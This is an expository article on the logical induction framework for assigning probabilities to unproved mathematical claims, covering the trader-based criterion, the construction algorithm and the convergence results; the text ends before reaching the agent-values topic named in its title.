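# Logical induction: what it guarantees, why its probabilities are never final, and what that suggests for agents whose values are unfinished

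## Uncertainty about mathematics and the betting standard for it

Logical induction is a standard for reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in *Logical Induction* (2016). The standard treats a reasoner's probabilities as betting prices, and the reasoner meets it if no betting strategy of a certain kind can make unlimited money at those prices while risking only a limited amount.

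The axioms of arithmetic determine whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and well-known programs can compute the answer. A person who has not run such a program still does not know the digit, and if they had to bet on its being a 7, one chance in ten would be a sensible estimate. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things already known, and more thinking can reduce it without new observations. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast it with uncertainty about how a coin tossed out of sight has landed, which no amount of thinking can resolve.

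Mathematicians work with logical uncertainty all the time. Yuan (2016) pointed out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that, before any test for divisors, a reasonable probability that a very large number N is prime is 1/ln N, roughly the share of primes among the numbers near N. For a number of about a hundred digits, this is 1 in 230. Checking the last digit and finding that the number is odd doubles the probability to 1 in 115, although the number itself has not changed. Beliefs about famous conjectures shift in a similar way. In the discussion under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield quoted the topologist John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about which three-dimensional shapes are really spheres. Experts did not agree on whether it was true until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it. The evidence for the broader conjecture had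 no direct bearing on Poincaré's, but it led most of them to think that both were true.

### Why ordinary probability cannot be unsure of a digit

Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because B holds in every possibility in which A holds. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then this can be proved in arithmetic, and a provable statement follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. So the probability of a 7 must be at least as high as the probability of 1 + 1 = 2, which is 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument shows that "the digit is not a 7" must have probability 1, so the probability of a 7 must be 0. A probability of one in ten breaks the law in both cases. A reasoner that obeys the law must already believe everything that its axioms imply, which philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience.

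The statistician Good (1950) found this problem in his own theory in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. His example was the millionth figure of π, which nobody had then calculated. He thought it natural, at least for betting, to give a probability of about 1/10 to the claim that this figure is a 7, but his axioms required him to reject that judgement. To fix this, he suggested changing the axiom that gave equivalent propositions the same probability, so that it applied only "if you have seen" that they are equivalent. A set of beliefs that conflicts with a theorem then becomes unreasonable only once the believer has seen the proof. Good considered the matter practical, since applied mathematicians and chess players often save time by assuming a theorem that merely looks very likely.

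The amended axiom leaves a gap, because it allows someone who has not calculated the millionth digit to give a 7 a probability of 1/10 or, equally well, 97/100. Garrabrant and colleagues object that later proposals of the same type also relax the law until a proof is found, without settling what the probability should be in the meantime.

The subject's other source is an account of what finished beliefs would look like. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, developed the notion of coherence that logical induction uses. Yuan states it as three rules: a logical truth gets probability 1, equivalent sentences get the same probability, and the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B". These rules imply the law that a sentence is never more probable than its consequences. If A implies B, then "B and A" is equivalent to A,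 so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), which is at least P(A).

Yuan adds a theorem that he believes is Gaifman's. A coherent assignment that gives the axioms probability 1 amounts to a probability distribution over the models of the axioms, the mathematical structures in which all the axioms hold. A theorem holds in every model, so it gets probability 1. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute holds in some models and fails in others, so a coherent reasoner can be unsure about it. But the 87,653rd digit of π is the same in every model, so a coherent reasoner can't be unsure about that. Coherence is a fair description of a reasoner that has finished thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues keep it as the ideal that probabilities should approach in the limit, but their own criterion is meant for a reasoner that is still thinking.

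### Proofs, prices and plausible worlds

Time is divided into days, and a deductive process runs in the background. This is a computable procedure that has listed finitely many proved sentences by each day and eventually lists everything the axioms prove. The usual example uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and by day n lists every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters. Nate Soares, one of the five authors, gave a more everyday picture when he announced the result in MIRI's *New paper*. In his example, the deductive process is a community of mathematicians and programmers who produce proofs, and the reasoner watches them and guesses which open claims will turn out true, such as the claim that a certain computer program has a bug.

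Each day the reasoner gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1, which is the probability it assigns to the sentence that day. The price is also what the reasoner treats as the dollar value of a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. At a price of 0.75, the reasoner will buy or sell shares for 75 cents. Some program must generate the whole sequence of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues have the reasoner write the prices out explicitly to separate what it already believes from what it could work out. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to stop and count to tell whether a long sum of ones is even.

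On any given day most sentences are still open, and a share in an open sentence has no settled value. The definitions therefore value the share in every plausible world, which is an assignment of true and false to sentences that does not contradict, by propositional logic, what the deductive process has proved so far. Propositional logic covers only "and", "or", "not" and "if". It requires that exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true, and that "A or B" is true when at least one of its parts is. It treats a sentence like "every number has property P" as a single unit, so an assignment can make that sentence true and "3 has property P" false, and still be plausible until the deductive process lists the implication between them. Early on, there are plausible worlds in which the digit of π is both a 7 and an 8.

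Many plausible worlds are therefore impossible. The definition deliberately includes them because a reasoner with limited time cannot tell which worlds are impossible. As the list of proofs grows, it permanently rules out more worlds.

### Traders and the limits on them

A trader is a betting strategy. Each day it turns the history of prices, including that day's, into an order to buy shares in some sentences and sell shares in others. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 0.90, a share of its negation costs 0.05, and a share of Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, costs 0.98. The trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" and sells three of its negation and one of Goldbach's conjecture. It pays 3.60 and receives 1.13, so the order's net cost is 2.47.

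The value of the trader's holdings then depends on the plausible world. Once the deductive process has listed "1 + 1 = 2", the four shares are worth 4 dollars in every plausible world and the trader owes nothing on the negation. The trader is ahead by 1.53 dollars in worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is false and by 0.53 dollars in worlds where it is true. Before then, there are also plausible worlds in which 1 + 1 is not 2, and in the worst of them the trader is down by 6.47 dollars.

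Traders work under two restrictions. If either were missing, no program could meet the standard, at least for a language rich enough to describe the program that sets the prices.

One restriction is that the size of an order must vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price makes only a small change in the order. This is needed because the reasoner sets today's prices based on the orders they will attract, and those orders depend on today's prices. Suppose a sentence χ is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.50. Without the restriction, a trader could buy a share of χ at every price below 0.50 and sell a share at every price from 0.50 upwards. The reasoner would then lose at every price it could choose. At 0.49, for example, χ is true and the trader gets a dollar for 49 cents, while at 0.50 χ is false and the trader has sold a worthless share for 50 cents.

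A continuous strategy cannot do this, because its order must pass through zero as it shifts from buying to selling. It might buy one share at 0.49, sell one at 0.51, and adjust the order evenly between those prices. At 0.50 it then places no order, so the reasoner can set that price without losing anything to it. The algorithm that meets the criterion depends on finding such prices. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest interpreting continuity as a trader's inability to see prices with more than finite precision.

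The other restriction is on time. A trader must produce its strategy for day n in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of n. A trader limited to n² steps has a million of them on day 1,000, far too few to try every possible string of a thousand bits. A trader with no such limit would beat any reasoner. The prices come from a program, so this trader could run the program, work out the price of χ exactly, and place a fixed order on the winning side. The continuity rule would allow this, because a fixed order does not vary with the prices. The reasoner must therefore be able to do more computation than each trader it faces.

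Computer scientists call this limit polynomial time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the paper, that this choice is not crucial to the definition. They chose it largely because the class of polynomial-time procedures is mathematically convenient. A limit that gave traders less time would produce a reasoner that runs faster but catches fewer patterns.

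### Exploitation, in two bets

A trader's net worth in a plausible world is its cash plus the value of its shares, where each share is worth 1 dollar if its sentence is true in that world and nothing if it is false. Shares the trader has sold count as debts. The trader exploits the prices if its net worth can grow without limit but its losses can never exceed some fixed sum, considering every day and every world plausible on that day.

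The logical induction criterion requires that no trader exploit the prices. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion for a given deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues proved, by giving an algorithm, that every deductive process has one.

Suppose a sentence and its negation are each priced at $0.60. A trader sells one share of each and takes in $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the trader owes $1 and keeps $0.20, whatever the sentence is about. If the trader repeats this every day for a hundred days and the prices then change to sum to $1, its gain stops at $20, so it has not exploited the prices. If the prices stay at $0.60 forever, the trader's net worth after n days is $0.20 × n in every plausible world. Its net worth never falls below zero and rises without limit, so the trader exploits the prices.

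Selling one share of each every day would lose 0.10 a day if both prices later fell to 0.45. A better trader adds the two prices, subtracts 1, and sells that many shares of each, or none if the result is negative. The size of this order varies continuously with the prices. At 0.60 and 0.60, the trader sells a fifth of a share of each and earns 0.04 a day, less than the 0.20 from selling a full share of each, but it never loses money. So a logical inductor cannot overprice such a pair by 0.20 on infinitely many days, even if the prices are sound for long stretches in between.

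Now suppose a share in a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute costs 0.50 dollars every day, and a trader buys one share a day. After n days it has spent 0.50 × n dollars on n shares. It is ahead by 0.50 × n dollars in the worlds where the sentence is true and behind by the same amount in the worlds where it is false. Both kinds of world stay plausible forever, so the possible loss has no bound, and the trader does not exploit the prices however large its possible gain becomes. Stopping after twenty shares would limit its possible loss to 10 dollars, but it would also limit its possible gain to 10 dollars, so the trader still would not exploit the prices.

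The result changes if the sentence is eventually proved. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a market in which "1 + 1 = 2" costs $0.50 every day, and a trader that buys one share of it daily. Suppose the deductive process lists the sentence on day 100. The trader's largest possible loss is $49.50, on day 99, in the worlds where the sentence is false. On day 100 those worlds are ruled out, and the trader is ahead by $50 in every world that remains. It then gains another $0.50 a day, so its gains grow without limit while its losses stay bounded. The bound may be very large, since the definition requires only that one exist.

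A trader can exploit the market even if no proof ever settles the sentences it holds shares in. Suppose that "A or B" has a proof but neither A nor B does, and that a share of A costs 0.20 dollars and a share of B costs 0.30. Ten shares of each cost 5 dollars. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the twenty shares are together worth at least 10 dollars. A trader that could keep buying at these prices would exploit the market. If the definition counted only the money paid out when a proof appears, it would not count this as exploitation.

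### What the criterion weakens in the Dutch book argument

Betting arguments for the laws of probability are much older than logical induction. Frank Ramsey, in work published in 1931, and Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, based theirs on the Dutch book, which is a set of bets, each fair at the reasoner's own prices, that together lose the reasoner money however things turn out. The pair of shares at 0.60 is a simple example. Under the classical argument, the reasoner counts as irrational on the first day, after losing 20 cents, and only prices that obey the laws of probability protect the reasoner from all such bets.

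For mathematical claims this demand is far too strong. Garrabrant and colleagues take the objection from the philosopher Ellery Eells, who argued in 1990 that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Say the reasoner prices the claim about the 87,653rd digit at 0.10. A bookmaker who has run the program and found a 7 buys the share for 10 cents and is certain of a dollar, since the digit could not have been anything else. A bookmaker who has found some other digit sells the share and keeps the 10 cents. The only safe prices are 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones, so the reasoner must again be logically omniscient, this time to avoid losing money.

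Like Ian Hacking in 1967, Eells wanted a weaker condition that a limited reasoner could satisfy. The logical induction criterion relaxes the classical one in several ways. It considers only bookmakers that work in polynomial time, so they cannot draw on every mathematical fact. It measures their risk by the plausible worlds, so a share in the digit bought for 10 cents could still turn out worthless until the deductive process has reached that digit. It also allows the reasoner to lose any finite amount. In Yuan's summary, an efficient bookmaker must not be able to make arbitrarily large amounts of money without taking on arbitrarily large risks.

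A limited reasoner needs this last concession most. It starts out ignorant of nearly everything its axioms imply, and it can learn which patterns hold only by having some of its prices turn out wrong. If one sure loss disqualified it, it would have to know all those implications from the first day.

Because of these concessions, the criterion does not protect a logical inductor from a bettor with much more computing time than the traders. Such a bettor can keep winning forever, for instance by calculating far-off digits of π when the reasoner can only price each possible value at about 0.10. The criterion also does not constrain the prices on any particular day.

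Garrabrant and colleagues argue for the criterion by showing how much follows from it. They collected seventeen properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed the criterion for two of them: a program must be able to generate the probabilities, and nobody should be able to run a Dutch book against them in practice. They then proved that ten others follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something about reasoning, much as the many consequences of the Dutch book condition count in favour of ordinary probability theory. But they grant that people could disagree about how well their algorithm achieves some of the ten, because it achieves them only in the long run or with errors that shrink slowly. A reasoner can fully meet the criterion even if its prices are nonsense for the first million days, as long as they are sound from then on.

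## An algorithm that meets the standard

To prove that logical inductors exist, Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that runs the traders itself. A subroutine called Budgeter limits what each trader can lose. Each day, another called TradingFirm combines the orders of a growing number of traders into one large order, and a third called MarketMaker sets prices at which that order can gain almost nothing.

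### Prices that leave a trader nothing to gain

MarketMaker sets prices for a single trader. It receives the trader's strategy for the day, which specifies how much the trader would buy or sell at every possible price, so it can calculate the trader's response to a price before setting it.

Suppose the trader trades shares of only one sentence and orders 1 − 2p shares when the price is p. At 0.30 it buys 0.4 of a share, and at 0.70 it sells 0.4 of a share. At 0.50 it orders nothing and so can't gain or lose, which is why MarketMaker sets the price at 0.50.

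Some orders don't reach zero at any price from 0 to 1. For example, a trader that orders 2 − p shares at price p still buys one share at a price of 1. MarketMaker then sets the price at 1, and the trader pays a dollar for the share, breaking even if the sentence is true and losing the dollar if it is false. Likewise, a trader that still sells at a price of 0 receives nothing for its shares, so it cannot profit.

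To show that a suitable price always exists, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that adds the number of shares ordered to the price, then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. They admit that adding shares to prices is odd, but the rule is useful because of its fixed points, the prices it leaves unchanged. At a fixed point the trader either orders nothing, buys at a price of 1 or sells at a price of 0, so it cannot gain.

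With one sentence, there must be a fixed point. The rule cannot lower a price of 0 or raise a price of 1, and its adjustment varies continuously with the price because the order does. The adjustment must therefore be zero somewhere from 0 to 1. With many sentences, the order for each can depend on the prices of all the others, so Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point unmoved.

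MarketMaker looks for the fixed point by trying fractions one after another until it finds prices that are close enough. Applying the rule repeatedly would not be reliable. For the order 1 − 2p, the rule turns p into 1 − p, so a price that starts at 0.30 alternates between 0.70 and 0.30 forever.

MarketMaker cannot always find exact prices, because the fixed point may be irrational. If the trader orders 1 − 2p² shares at price p, the fixed point is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. At 0.70 the trader buys 0.02 of a share and gains 0.6 cents if the sentence is true. MarketMaker allows a possible gain of up to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and about 0.8 cents on day 7. A price of 0.70 is therefore close enough on day 7 but not on day 8. Over all days these limits add up to no more than a dollar, so the trader's gains are bounded and it cannot exploit the prices.

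### From one trader to all of them

The criterion requires that none of the infinitely many polynomial-time traders exploit the prices, but MarketMaker can protect the prices against only one trader. TradingFirm therefore combines the traders into one that exploits the prices if any of them does. If it just added up their orders, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains, so Budgeter first limits how much each trader can lose.

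Suppose Budgeter gives a trader a budget of 10 dollars. Each day it checks the trader's net worth in every plausible world. If the trader is already down by 8 dollars in one of them, and today's order could lose 4 more there, only 2 dollars of the budget remain, so Budgeter halves the order. If the trader's unscaled orders would have lost 10 dollars or more in some plausible world, Budgeter cancels all the trader's orders from the next day on. Budgeter doesn't change the orders of a trader whose possible losses never reach the budget.

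The algorithm uses the list of proofs only in these budget checks. MarketMaker doesn't need the list because it limits the trader's gains under every assignment of true and false, including those the proofs have ruled out. If one trader keeps buying "1 + 1 = 2" and another keeps selling it, both draw on their budgets until the proof appears, because each loses money in some plausible world. The proof then rules out the worlds in which the buyer loses. A buyer whose budget has lasted that long can keep buying without limit, while the seller can't keep selling, so the price moves towards 1.

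TradingFirm also needs a list of all polynomial-time traders, but no program can tell in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues instead list every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit. TradingFirm runs each program up to its limit, and if the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it counts as placing no order. Every polynomial-time trader appears on this list with a limit it meets.

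Nobody can know in advance how large a budget a trader will need, so TradingFirm runs copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on. For example, the trader that bought a share of "1 + 1 = 2" for 0.50 dollars every day was down 49.50 dollars at worst. Its copies with budgets of 49 dollars or less would have stopped before the proof came, but the copy with 50 dollars would have kept buying and gained without limit.

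The trader at position k on the list joins on day k, and the firm multiplies the orders from that trader's copy with a budget of b dollars by a weight of 2^−(k+b). The weights add up to 1. Even if every copy lost its entire budget, the firm would lose only 2 dollars.

Suppose that trader number 3 exploits the prices and that its losses never reach 5 dollars. Its copy with a budget of 5 dollars has a weight of 2⁻⁸, or 1/256. When that copy is worth 256,000 dollars, it adds 1,000 dollars to the firm's net worth, and all the other copies together can subtract at most 2 dollars. The copy's net worth can grow without limit, so the firm's can too, which means the firm also exploits the prices. But MarketMaker sets prices that keep the firm's gains within a dollar. So trader number 3 cannot exploit the prices, and the same argument applies to every other trader on the list.

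This argument also gives a limit on how much each trader can make. If the firm can gain at most 1 dollar and the other copies can lose at most 2, trader number 3's copy can never be worth more than 3 × 256, or 768 dollars. In general, the limit for trader number k with a budget of b dollars is 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader number 100 with a budget of 50 dollars, that is more than 10⁴⁵ dollars. The algorithm stops every trader from making unlimited money, but for most traders the limit is too high to matter in practice.

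### Running time

The algorithm is computable, which means only that it eventually finishes each day's prices. For every set of prices it tries, MarketMaker must check the firm's possible gain under every assignment of true and false to the sentences in the order. An order covering 300 sentences has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ such assignments, and new traders keep joining. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal". They give no formula for it because it depends heavily on the sequence in which the algorithm lists the traders and tries the fractions.

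A user also cannot direct the algorithm's effort. Someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture cannot make the algorithm concentrate on sentences that might help settle it. Garrabrant and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

The running time also depends on which traders the algorithm includes. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* describes the same construction with a larger class of traders, which are allowed more than polynomial time. The resulting algorithm is still a logical inductor because the larger class includes every polynomial-time trader, and it can also learn patterns that a polynomial-time trader would take too long to work out.

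The post uses this second inductor to show that a weighted average of two logical inductors for the same deductive process is not always a logical inductor, which answers a question from the researcher Sam Eisenstat. Suppose one inductor prices every sentence in a series at 0.50, while the one with the more powerful traders prices the true ones near 1 and the false ones near 0. Their average is about 0.75 for a true sentence and 0.25 for a false one. A polynomial-time trader that could never work out which sentences are true can now tell from the prices, and can profit by buying at 0.75 and selling at 0.25.

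### No guarantee by a given date

A user might accept a slow algorithm if they knew how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any logical inductor, no program can calculate the wait for every theorem.

Suppose a program could take any sentence and margin of error and compute a day after which the sentence's price will stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof. The other tries smaller and smaller margins and looks for a price outside the margin after the computed day, such as a price of 0.80 when the margin is 0.01. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search will find a proof. If it is not, its price settles below 1, as a later section explains, so the second search will find such a price once the margin is small enough. But no program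 can decide, for every sentence, whether the axioms prove it when those axioms are strong enough to describe computer programs, as those of arithmetic are.

Another theorem makes the problem worse for anyone with a deadline. If two computable sequences of prices differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, someone sets all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on the 23rd day, and the result is still a logical inductor. A trader might buy a thousand shares for nothing that day and end up 1,000 dollars richer, but one bad day can add only a fixed amount to the trader's profits.

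A trader may base its orders after day 23 on that day's prices, so changing those prices could change its orders on every later day. Garrabrant and colleagues prevent this in their proof by giving the trader a built-in copy of the original prices to use in place of the altered ones. Only finitely many prices differ, so the copy is finite and the trader still runs in polynomial time.

This is why the criterion alone cannot guarantee sound prices by a certain date. Watching a reasoner's prices cannot settle whether it meets the criterion, because any finite record of them could be the start of a logical inductor. A guarantee that names a date would have to come from the details of a particular algorithm, such as the order in which it lists the traders. The limit of 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars does depend on such details, but it limits a trader's winnings and gives no date by which the prices will be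 accurate.

### Success for one list of proofs or for all of them

The criterion applies to prices relative to one deductive process at a time, and it is far too easy to meet in the unusual case where the axioms contradict each other. Once the deductive process has listed enough of the contradiction, there are no plausible worlds left in which to measure a trader's net worth. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, no trader then exploits any prices. Even prices fixed at 0.50 for every sentence forever would meet the criterion.

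If the axioms are consistent, a list of prices that never changes always fails the standard. For a list that a program can generate, this is because a logical inductor's prices must approach 1 for theorems and settle below 1 for all other sentences. If the prices never change, theorems must be at exactly 1 from the start and all other sentences below 1. A program could then tell whether a sentence is a theorem by looking up its price, but no program can do this for every sentence of arithmetic.

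*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a constant list would fail even if no program had to generate it. The argument uses an endless series of claims for which the axioms allow every combination of true and false. The first ten claims have 1,024 possible patterns of true and false, and exactly one holds. The prices of the patterns must add up to $1, or a trader could profit from the mismatch. At least one pattern therefore costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar, so a dollar buys at least 1,024 shares in it.

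A trader can therefore work through the patterns for longer and longer series of claims. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends a dollar on the next pattern. The prices never change, so it gets its dollar back each time and can never lose more than a dollar in total. But its possible winnings double with each claim added to the series, so it exploits the prices. A comment under the post pointed out that some of the claims in the post's original example implied others, and suggested a series in which none do.

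The limit probabilities of a logical inductor, which its prices approach but never finish reaching, are themselves a constant list, so even someone who could start with them on the first day would fail the criterion. According to the post, this suggests that the criterion is too strong, because the trader is ahead only on rare days. Even in the world where it does best, it is down by a dollar most of the time.

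One suggested remedy is to count a trader as exploiting the prices only if its net worth goes to infinity. The same comment sketches a trader that would beat any constant list even under this rule. The trader picks a growing series of sentences so that the claim that the first n are all true is priced at 2⁻ⁿ or less, and it spends 2⁻ⁿ dollars on that claim. Each purchase gets it at least one share, and its total spending never exceeds a dollar. If all the sentences are true, all these shares pay out.

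Researchers have since worked out, but not published, a looser criterion that the limit probabilities do meet. As one of them recalls the result, any method that meets the looser criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one.

It makes sense to judge methods this way because a fixed sequence of prices can meet the criterion for one set of axioms and fail it for another. Suppose a program prints the prices of a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic and ignores the proofs it receives. It meets the criterion for Peano arithmetic. Now take a sentence that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes, and add it to the axioms. The new deductive process lists the sentence, but the program's price for it stays well below 1, so a trader can buy it every day and make unlimited money. If the sentence's negation is added instead, a trader can do the same by selling. No single sequence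 of prices can meet the criterion in both cases, because the sentence's price would have to approach 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm handles both because it takes the list of proofs as an input. To succeed with every deductive process, a method must learn from the proofs it receives. A method that succeeds with a single process may simply have the right answers built in. The definition of a logical inductor does not distinguish between these two kinds of method.

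### Why a cheaper version is hard to find

When a method takes too much computation to run exactly, people often cut it short. A program that calculates π from an infinite series, for example, stops after enough terms, and there is a proven bound on its error. Nobody has yet found a similar bound for a shortened version of logical induction.

The criterion is difficult to meet because it covers every polynomial-time trader. Even traders far down the list, with tiny weights, can't safely be left out, because if a trader can make unlimited money, a billionth of its winnings is also unlimited. A firm that included only the first million traders would protect the prices against those traders but might leave the prices exploitable by trader number 1,000,001. The algorithm therefore has to bring in every trader eventually, including countless ones that look for patterns of no interest to anyone.

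A weaker criterion could require only that simple traders cannot exploit the prices. A trader's simplicity could be measured by the length of the shortest program that produces its strategy, and the algorithm could start with the simplest traders. It would then learn patterns with short descriptions and could ignore those that only a long and arbitrary program would pick up. This is only a suggestion so far, and it would weaken the guarantees, since the prices might never reflect a pattern that only a complicated trader can detect.

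Garrabrant and colleagues suggested a more practical experiment. It would take a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, then use gradient descent, a standard technique that improves numbers in small steps, to find roughly stable prices. They based their hope on a comparison with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which combines the forecasts of all possible programs. No computer can run this ideal predictor, but practical methods that combine many forecasts often predict very well. They wrote in 2016 that only experiments could show whether cut-down markets would learn logical patterns equally well, and that nobody had yet tested this.

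## A sentence whose probability keeps changing: why prices settle and are never final

Suppose the price of a sentence swings forever between below 0.40 and above 0.60. If the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence, no proof will ever show that one of these prices was wrong. A trader can still exploit the swings, and Garrabrant and colleagues use such a trader to prove that a logical inductor's prices settle.

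### Fifty swings

The trader buys one share when the price is below 0.40, sells it when the price is above 0.60, and then repeats. It does not have to predict when the price will turn, because it only reacts to the current price.

The table follows the trader's net worth at the least favourable prices it accepts, 0.40 for buying and 0.60 for selling.

| Moment | Worth if the sentence is false | Worth if the sentence is true |
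|---|---|---|
| After the 1st purchase | −$0.40 | $0.60 |
| After the 1st sale | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| After the 2nd purchase | −$0.20 | $0.80 |
| After the 2nd sale | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| After the 3rd purchase | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| After the 50th purchase | $9.40 | $10.40 |
| After the 50th sale | $10.00 | $10.00 |

Whether the sentence is true matters only while the trader holds a share. The trader's net loss never exceeds 40 cents, and from the third purchase on it has no net loss in any plausible world. It gains at least 20 cents with every swing, so if the swings never stop, it exploits the prices.

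### What the short argument leaves out

This trader breaks the rule that orders must vary continuously with prices. At 0.399 it buys a whole share and at 0.401 it buys nothing. The full proof replaces the sharp thresholds with gradual ones. The trader starts buying when the price drops below 0.45 and buys more the lower the price is, until at 0.40 it buys everything it still lacks of one share. Likewise, it starts selling above 0.55 and at 0.60 sells everything it has. If it holds H shares, its order for the day is

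(1 − H) × b − H × s,

where b rises evenly from 0 to 1 as the price falls from 0.45 to 0.40, and s rises evenly from 0 to 1 as the price climbs from 0.55 to 0.60.

Suppose the trader starts with no shares and the price is 0.43, 0.41 and 0.38 on three successive days. The trader buys 0.40 of a share, then 0.48, then the remaining 0.12, and pays about 41 cents in all. If the price then rises to 0.57 and later to 0.62, the trader sells 0.40 of a share and then the other 0.60, and receives 60 cents in all.

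This trader buys every share for less than 45 cents and sells every share for more than 55 cents. In each full swing, it buys and sells at least one whole share, so it gains at least 10 cents. Fifty swings bring in at least 5 dollars, half of what the first trader was guaranteed, and it is never down more than 45 cents.

The limit of one share matters as much as the gradual orders. Without it, a trader could buy a share every day the price is below 0.40 and sell them all once the price is above 0.60. Suppose the price stays low for 10 days, then later for 100 days, then for 1,000. If the trader buys at 0.40 and sells at 0.60, it makes 2 dollars on the first batch, 20 on the second and 200 on the third. But just before it sells the second batch, it has spent 40 dollars on those shares, which are worthless if the sentence is false, so it would then be down 38 dollars. Before the third sale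 it would be down 378 dollars, and before the sale of a fourth batch of 10,000 shares, 3,778. Every batch makes a profit, but the possible losses have no bound, so this trader does not exploit the prices.

A trader that limits itself to one share has to track its holdings, which depend on all its earlier orders. It can still write down its strategy quickly enough, because the strategy for day n repeats the same few formulas n times.

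### The convergence theorem

The theorem states that for every logical inductor and every sentence, the price approaches a single number as the days go on without end. In symbols, the limit

P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ) as n → ∞

exists for every sentence φ, where Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n. The number P∞(φ) is the sentence's limit probability.

The proof for 0.40 and 0.60 works for any two thresholds. A price that does not settle must cross some band infinitely often in both directions. Even if the band is very narrow, such as 0.5000 to 0.5002, and a trader gains only a small fraction of a cent per swing, its gains still grow without limit. Nobody has to find the band in advance, because for every pair of thresholds some trader has them built into its program, and the criterion requires that none of these traders exploit the prices.

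A price can converge and still change every day. Suppose that from day 10 onwards the price is 0.50 + 1/n on even days and 0.50 − 1/n on odd ones. It is 0.60 on day 10, about 0.41 on day 11 and 0.51 on day 100. Yet it crosses any given band of prices only finitely many times, so no trader with fixed thresholds can make unlimited money from it.

In Garrabrant and colleagues' own algorithm, the limit on each trader's winnings also limits the number of large swings. Suppose the one-share trader is number 20 on the algorithm's list. Its losses never reach a dollar, so its copy with a budget of 1 dollar can trade freely. This copy can never be worth more than 3 × 2²¹ dollars, or about 6.3 million. At 10 cents a swing, the price can swing between 0.40 and 0.60 at most about 63 million times after the trader joins on day 20. This limit doesn't give a date for the last swing, because any amount of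 time can pass between swings.

### Why the limit obeys the laws of probability

A price could still settle on the wrong value, such as 0.95 for a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out the same way, by describing a trader that would profit from such a price.

A theorem's limit probability must be 1. Suppose it were 0.95. From some day onwards, the deductive process would have listed the theorem and the theorem's price would stay below 0.96. A trader that bought one share a day from then on would gain more than 4 cents per share in every plausible world. It would therefore exploit the prices, which the logical induction criterion rules out. Similarly, if the axioms refute a sentence, its limit probability must be 0, because otherwise a trader could exploit the prices by selling a share every day.

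This trader's starting day is a number written into its program. The criterion covers every program, including the one that happens to contain the right number, so the trader doesn't have to find out when the price has settled, which could be impossible.

Suppose the axioms leave two sentences A and B open but prove that they are not both true. The laws of probability then require P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). Suppose the limit probabilities were instead 0.30 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.60 for "A or B". Once prices are close to these values and the proof is on the list, a trader can sell a share of A and a share of B for about 70 cents in total and buy a share of "A or B" for about 60. If A or B is true, the dollar the trader receives for "A or B" covers the dollar it owes on the true sentence. If neither is true, no shares pay out. The trader therefore keeps about 10 cents in every plausible world,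 and it can repeat the trade every day. If "A or B" were priced too high, the trader would profit from the opposite trades.

It follows from Gaifman's work that these laws are enough to make the limit probabilities a probability distribution over the complete consistent extensions of the axioms. Each such extension adds to the axioms either the sentence or its negation for every open sentence, without producing a contradiction. These extensions are the plausible worlds that remain once everything provable has been proved. This result is why we call the prices probabilities.

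For example, suppose the axioms prove that A implies B but decide neither, and the limit probabilities are 0.30 for A and 0.70 for B. No consistent extension contains A without B, so the extensions that contain both sentences have a total weight of 0.30, those that contain only B have 0.40, and those that contain neither have 0.30. The weights differ between logical inductors, as the section after next explains.

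### Why no day's prices are the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives a price above 0 to only finitely many sentences on any day. It prices all the others at 0, including infinitely many theorems. If a sentence is too long for the algorithm to have processed, it and its negation are both priced at 0, although their probabilities should add up to 1.

More computing power would not fix this. If the axioms are as strong as those of arithmetic, no program can generate a coherent set of prices, so every logical inductor's prices are incoherent on every day. Nor can any program approximate the limit probabilities, even to within 0.10.

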